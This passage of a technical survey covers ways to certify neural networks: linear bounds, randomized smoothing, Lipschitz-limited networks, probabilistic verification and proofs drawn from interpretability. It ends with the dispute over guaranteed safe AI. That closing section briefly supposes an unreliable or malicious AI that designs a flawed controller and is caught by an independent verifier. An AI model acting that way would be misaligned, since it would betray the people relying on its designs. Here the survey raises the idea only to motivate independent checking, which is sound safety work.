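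Hardware does not affect how tight a relaxation is, so without splits or additional constraints, the best bound for the example network is −36.75 on any computer. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues note in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) that bound propagation already scales to networks with millions of neurons, but usually becomes less effective as the radius grows.

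Chiu and colleagues got their improvement from a better relaxation. For ℓ2 perturbations, α-CROWN relaxes each layer over a box. When the region is an n-dimensional ball, the corners of the box around it are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Chiu and colleagues instead keep more of the region's true shape as it passes through each layer. The exact constraints would take too much computation, so they use simpler sufficient conditions and exploit the sparsity of convolutions on the GPU. On five networks for digits and CIFAR-10, they report gains in verified accuracy of 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods, before any branching.

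## Guarantees for networks that linear bounds cannot reach

When linear bounds are too loose or take too long to compute, researchers can still prove other kinds of statements about a network. Some of these proofs apply only to networks built or altered for the purpose.

| Method | What it guarantees | Which network | Largest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | With high confidence, the answer is the same throughout an ℓ2 ball | A smoothed version of any classifier | Large pretrained ImageNet classifiers |
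| Limited Lipschitz constant | The answer is the same throughout an ℓ2 ball | A network designed for this | ImageNet classifier with 2 billion parameters |
| Probabilistic verification | Most inputs from a given distribution meet the condition | A given network | Fully connected CIFAR-10 network with about 12.6 million parameters |
| Proof from a known mechanism | A minimum accuracy over all inputs | A network that people have reverse-engineered | Transformers with one layer |

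### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses the network as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the network on many noisy copies of the image, and returns the most frequent class. This procedure is a new classifier, the smoothed classifier, and the guarantee applies only to it.

Suppose the network assigns class c to a noisy copy with probability p, where p is above ½. The smoothed classifier then returns c for every image within ℓ2 distance

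R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this formula in 2019. To see where it comes from, consider the region of images that the network assigns to class c. Among all regions with probability p, a half-space loses probability fastest when the centre of the noise moves away from it. The edge of that half-space is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image, and the probability falls to ½ only when the centre reaches the edge. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.16 for p = 0.99.

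Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certificate uses a lower confidence limit based on samples. If all n noisy copies receive class c, then p is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. The number of samples therefore limits the radius, however robust the network is:

| Noisy copies | Largest radius that can be certified |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
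| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

This limit probably explains a sudden drop in the results of *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). For handwritten digits with σ = 0.25, ordinary smoothing certified 69.0% of images at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1. Certifying a radius of 1, which is 4σ, would take about 218,000 samples at this confidence level.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), who propose a rival method in *LipNeXt*, object that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network per image, so most studies test at most 1,000 images. They also consider the usual risk of a false certificate, just under 0.1%, too high for security applications. That risk is easier to reduce than they suggest. If all the samples agree, lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed. Running time is a more serious problem,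 because the smoothed classifier also needs many runs for each ordinary prediction.

The formula does not depend on the network's depth, width or activation functions, so smoothing works with the largest image classifiers. Noise makes their predictions less accurate, but a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, can clean each copy first. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reported in 2022 that they could certify 71% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 this way. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses the same design with a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on unaltered images.

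### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

If a margin has Lipschitz constant K, moving the input by a distance r changes the margin by at most Kr. So if all of a network's margins are at least m at some image, the network gives the same answer within distance m/K of that image. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) covers the same relation for general ℓp norms. Once K is known, certifying an image takes a single run of the network.

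For an ordinary network this usually gives a poor bound. In the example network, f is 6 at the centre of the region and changes by at most 41 times the largest change in any input. At radius 2, this proves only that f ≥ 6 − 82 = −76, which is looser than the interval bound of −56. In a large network the constant is also overestimated, because the obvious way to bound it is to multiply the constants of the layers. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the layers' constants is 2 × 2 = 4.

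Designers can avoid this error by using orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each layer then has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product of the constants is also 1. Hu and colleagues' network, LipNeXt, combines such matrices with two other operations that preserve length. One takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. The other moves some channels to a neighbouring position in the image, which spreads information without a convolution. Hu and colleagues left out attention because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

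An ordinary gradient step would make the matrices non-orthogonal, so LipNeXt instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation. It approximates the rotation with the first few terms of a series and removes the accumulated error once per epoch. This adds at most five matrix multiplications to each update. The table gives clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius.

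| Network | Parameters | Radius 36/255: clean | Radius 36/255: certified | Radius 1: clean | Radius 1: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues claim a gain of 3 points at the smaller radius, but their comparison leaves out the version of BRONet trained on additional generated images. LipNeXt leads that version by only 0.5 points and has about 23 times as many parameters, although it did not use the additional images. On a 400-class subset, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

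Smoothing certifies 71% of ImageNet at radius 0.5, compared with 41.2% for LipNeXt at a smaller radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and much faster to compute, but they assume that its matrices are exactly orthogonal. Hu and colleagues trained the network in a 16-bit format with two to three significant decimal digits, so rounding errors could matter more than for the verifiers discussed earlier.

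### Comparing ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii

Most of the verified accuracies in earlier sections are for ℓ∞ balls. If n inputs each change by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is ε√n. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, √n is 388, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/255 reaches an ℓ2 distance of 1.52 from its centre. An ℓ2 ball of radius 1 therefore does not cover the whole ℓ∞ ball, but it does contain images that the ℓ∞ ball excludes, such as those in which one pixel value changes from 0 to 1.

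A certificate for one kind of ball therefore covers a ball of the other kind only if the certified ball contains it. On CIFAR-10, where √n is 55.4, an ℓ2 ball of radius 108/255 contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1.95/255. The largest CIFAR-10 version of LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at that ℓ2 radius, so its accuracy is verified to be at least that high for the ℓ∞ ball too. The best network in the 2026 competition's benchmark reached 66.04% at 2/255. The comparison disadvantages LipNeXt, because its certificates also cover many images outside the ℓ∞ ball.

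### Probabilistic verification

Probabilistic verification gives up the requirement that every input meets the condition. It asks whether

P(f(X) > 0) ≥ η

when X is a random input from a given distribution. The probability here describes the inputs, whereas in randomized smoothing the confidence level describes the certificate.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) answers this question with linear bounds and branch and bound. In the example network, the best linear bound proves f > −35 wherever x₁ < 1.12. If x₁ is uniform on [−2, 2], f is therefore above −35 with probability at least 78%. Splitting on the sign of a₁ proves f > −35 in both cases, which raises the proved probability to 100%.

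For each case, BaB-prob computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability that an input belongs to that case and meets the condition. It adds up these bounds over all cases and keeps splitting the case with the largest gap between its bounds until the totals are tight enough to give an answer. This makes the method sound and complete for ReLU networks if it can compute the probabilities exactly.

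In the experiments, Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probabilities by sampling, because exact calculation takes too long with many inputs. They report confidence above 99.99% for nearly all problems. The table shows the share of problems that each method decided within 120 seconds for η = 0.95. For BaB-prob, it shows the better of two splitting rules. PROVEN uses linear bounds without splitting, and PV splits the input region.

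| Benchmark | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 10.2% | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| cora | 19.4% | 17.2% | 58.9% |
| cifar100 | 49.0% | 7.0% | 57.0% |
| safeNLP | 35.3% | 41.5% | 99.8% |

The pattern matches ordinary verification, where splitting inputs works best for networks with few inputs. The experiments do not include ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, BaB-prob decided every problem for a fully connected network with ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, but only a third of the problems for a network with four convolutional layers.

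Once BaB-prob relies on sampling, plain sampling is a simpler alternative. If a network meets the condition on 180 random inputs in a row, we can say with 99.99% confidence that the probability of meeting it is at least 95%. This test works for a network of any size, although it needs many more samples when the true probability is close to 95%. Wang and Tsiotras acknowledge that sampling applies to arbitrary networks, but they compare BaB-prob only with analytical methods.

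### Proofs that use a network's mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned such explanations into proofs. They wanted to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all possible inputs, rather than robustness around one input.

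Their networks were Transformers with one attention layer, one head and about 8,300 parameters. Each read four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to return the largest. The researchers found that the attention weight on a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, and that the head copies whatever it attends to. The network therefore mostly copies the largest number.

A brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. The shorter proofs use the mechanism to check fewer cases and make worst-case assumptions about whatever the explanation leaves out. The table gives averages over 151 trained networks.

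| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without regrouping terms | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Combinations of two, with shortcuts for two matrix products | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. It works because attention computes a weighted average, so a network that is right on the simpler sequences is also right on mixtures of them. Making the proof another 16 times shorter loses 25 points. The shortcuts in the last row do not save a noticeable number of operations on a network this small, but they would on a larger one.

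Regrouping terms matters for the same reason as in linear bound propagation. Let x, y and z lie in [0, 1], and consider the sum of x − 10y and 10y + z. Minimising the two parts separately gives −10, because the first part is smallest at y = 1 and the second at y = 0. The average of the second part over z is 10y + 0.5. Moving this term into the first part cancels the y terms in both, and minimising the parts separately then gives the true minimum, 0.

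At equal proof length, Gross and colleagues got tighter bounds for networks that followed the proposed mechanism more closely. The main obstacle was small deviations with no visible structure. When they approximated three consecutive matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became useless. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors do not build up from layer to layer.

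Later studies applied the method to other small networks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that a layer of 512 ReLUs computes an integral by adding up rectangles. They proved upper bounds of 48% to 70% on the relative error of this approximation, while the actual error is 3% to 5%. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof was three times as fast as checking all 14,400 pairs, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Since brute force is easy at this size, these proofs are more useful for now for testing explanations than as safety guarantees.

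In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) worked at the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, but altered the model until part of it was easy to verify. He replaced the softmax and the activation function, removed the normalisation, and substituted short programs for some attention heads. The resulting circuit decides whether a closing quotation mark should be single or double. A solver proved it correct on all 1,280 listed prompts, and the checks took 67 seconds in total. Somani stresses that the proof covers only this constructed circuit and these prompts, not the unmodified model. For a similar task with brackets, no exact circuit used fewer than all 144 attention heads.

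Other researchers have tried to certify the explanations themselves. *BlockCert* (2025) records how closely a simplified version of each Transformer block matches the original on a set of prompts. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that an attention pattern persists in a neighbourhood of an input, and demonstrates this for up to four layers of a synthetic Transformer.

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions about unexplained errors with estimates of their typical effect. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has pursued this idea. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a way to estimate the average loss of wide, untrained networks from their weights with less computation than sampling. The estimate has no worst-case guarantee, and trained networks may be harder to analyse.

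### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

None of these methods comes close to proving that an advanced AI system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes an approach that does not depend on verifying a large network directly. It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that, according to the model, the system meets the specification. The proof may concern a probability, such as a limit on the chance of harm in a given period.

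The system being verified can be much simpler than the AI that designed it. For example, a large AI could design a small controller for a power station, and a verifier could check the controller against a model of the plant. Even if the AI were unreliable or malicious, a bad design would fail the check. Proof checkers for verifiers rely on the same principle.

Critics mostly accept this logic but doubt that anyone can supply the world model. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and even with perfect rules, a prover would need accurate data about starting conditions. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* uses biology as its main example. To prove that a molecule is harmless to people, one would have to model processes that biologists do not yet understand, down to the quantum chemistry. The speaker estimates that this would take about a thousand years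 of progress in microbiology.

A verifier also needs a definition of safety that a computer can evaluate, and there may be none for some problems, such as harmful text from language models. Even if philosophers one day defined safety precisely, a verifier would not help unless someone could turn the definition into a program.

There are also practical objections. Chip designers use formal proofs for small parts of a design but still rely on randomised tests for the whole. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports AI tools that write verified software, but argues that they cannot replace work on the safety of general AI systems, because developers who limited themselves to such tools would be uncompetitive.

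Supporters reply that past experience is a poor guide because AI is making proofs much easier to produce. Systems that prove theorems and translate informal requirements into formal ones could make verified software and hardware common. Supporters also expect attackers to become far more capable, which would make testing less adequate. Engineers can also design systems to be easier to verify. In 2023, a team proved double-precision division correct in 7.5 hours of computing by splitting the problem into parts.

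These replies are strongest for software and chips, where the program or circuit diagram is a nearly complete model of what needs to be proved. They do not settle the objection about the physical world, because a faster prover does not make a world model more accurate. The quadrotor benchmark has this problem on a small scale, since its certificates apply only to a model of the aircraft.

However, a world model can be inexact, as long as the range of behaviours it allows includes the real one. Engineers can specify such a range for a power station, whose components have known tolerances. For the effects of a new molecule or a persuasive message, the range might have to be so wide that the verifier could not prove even harmless actions safe.
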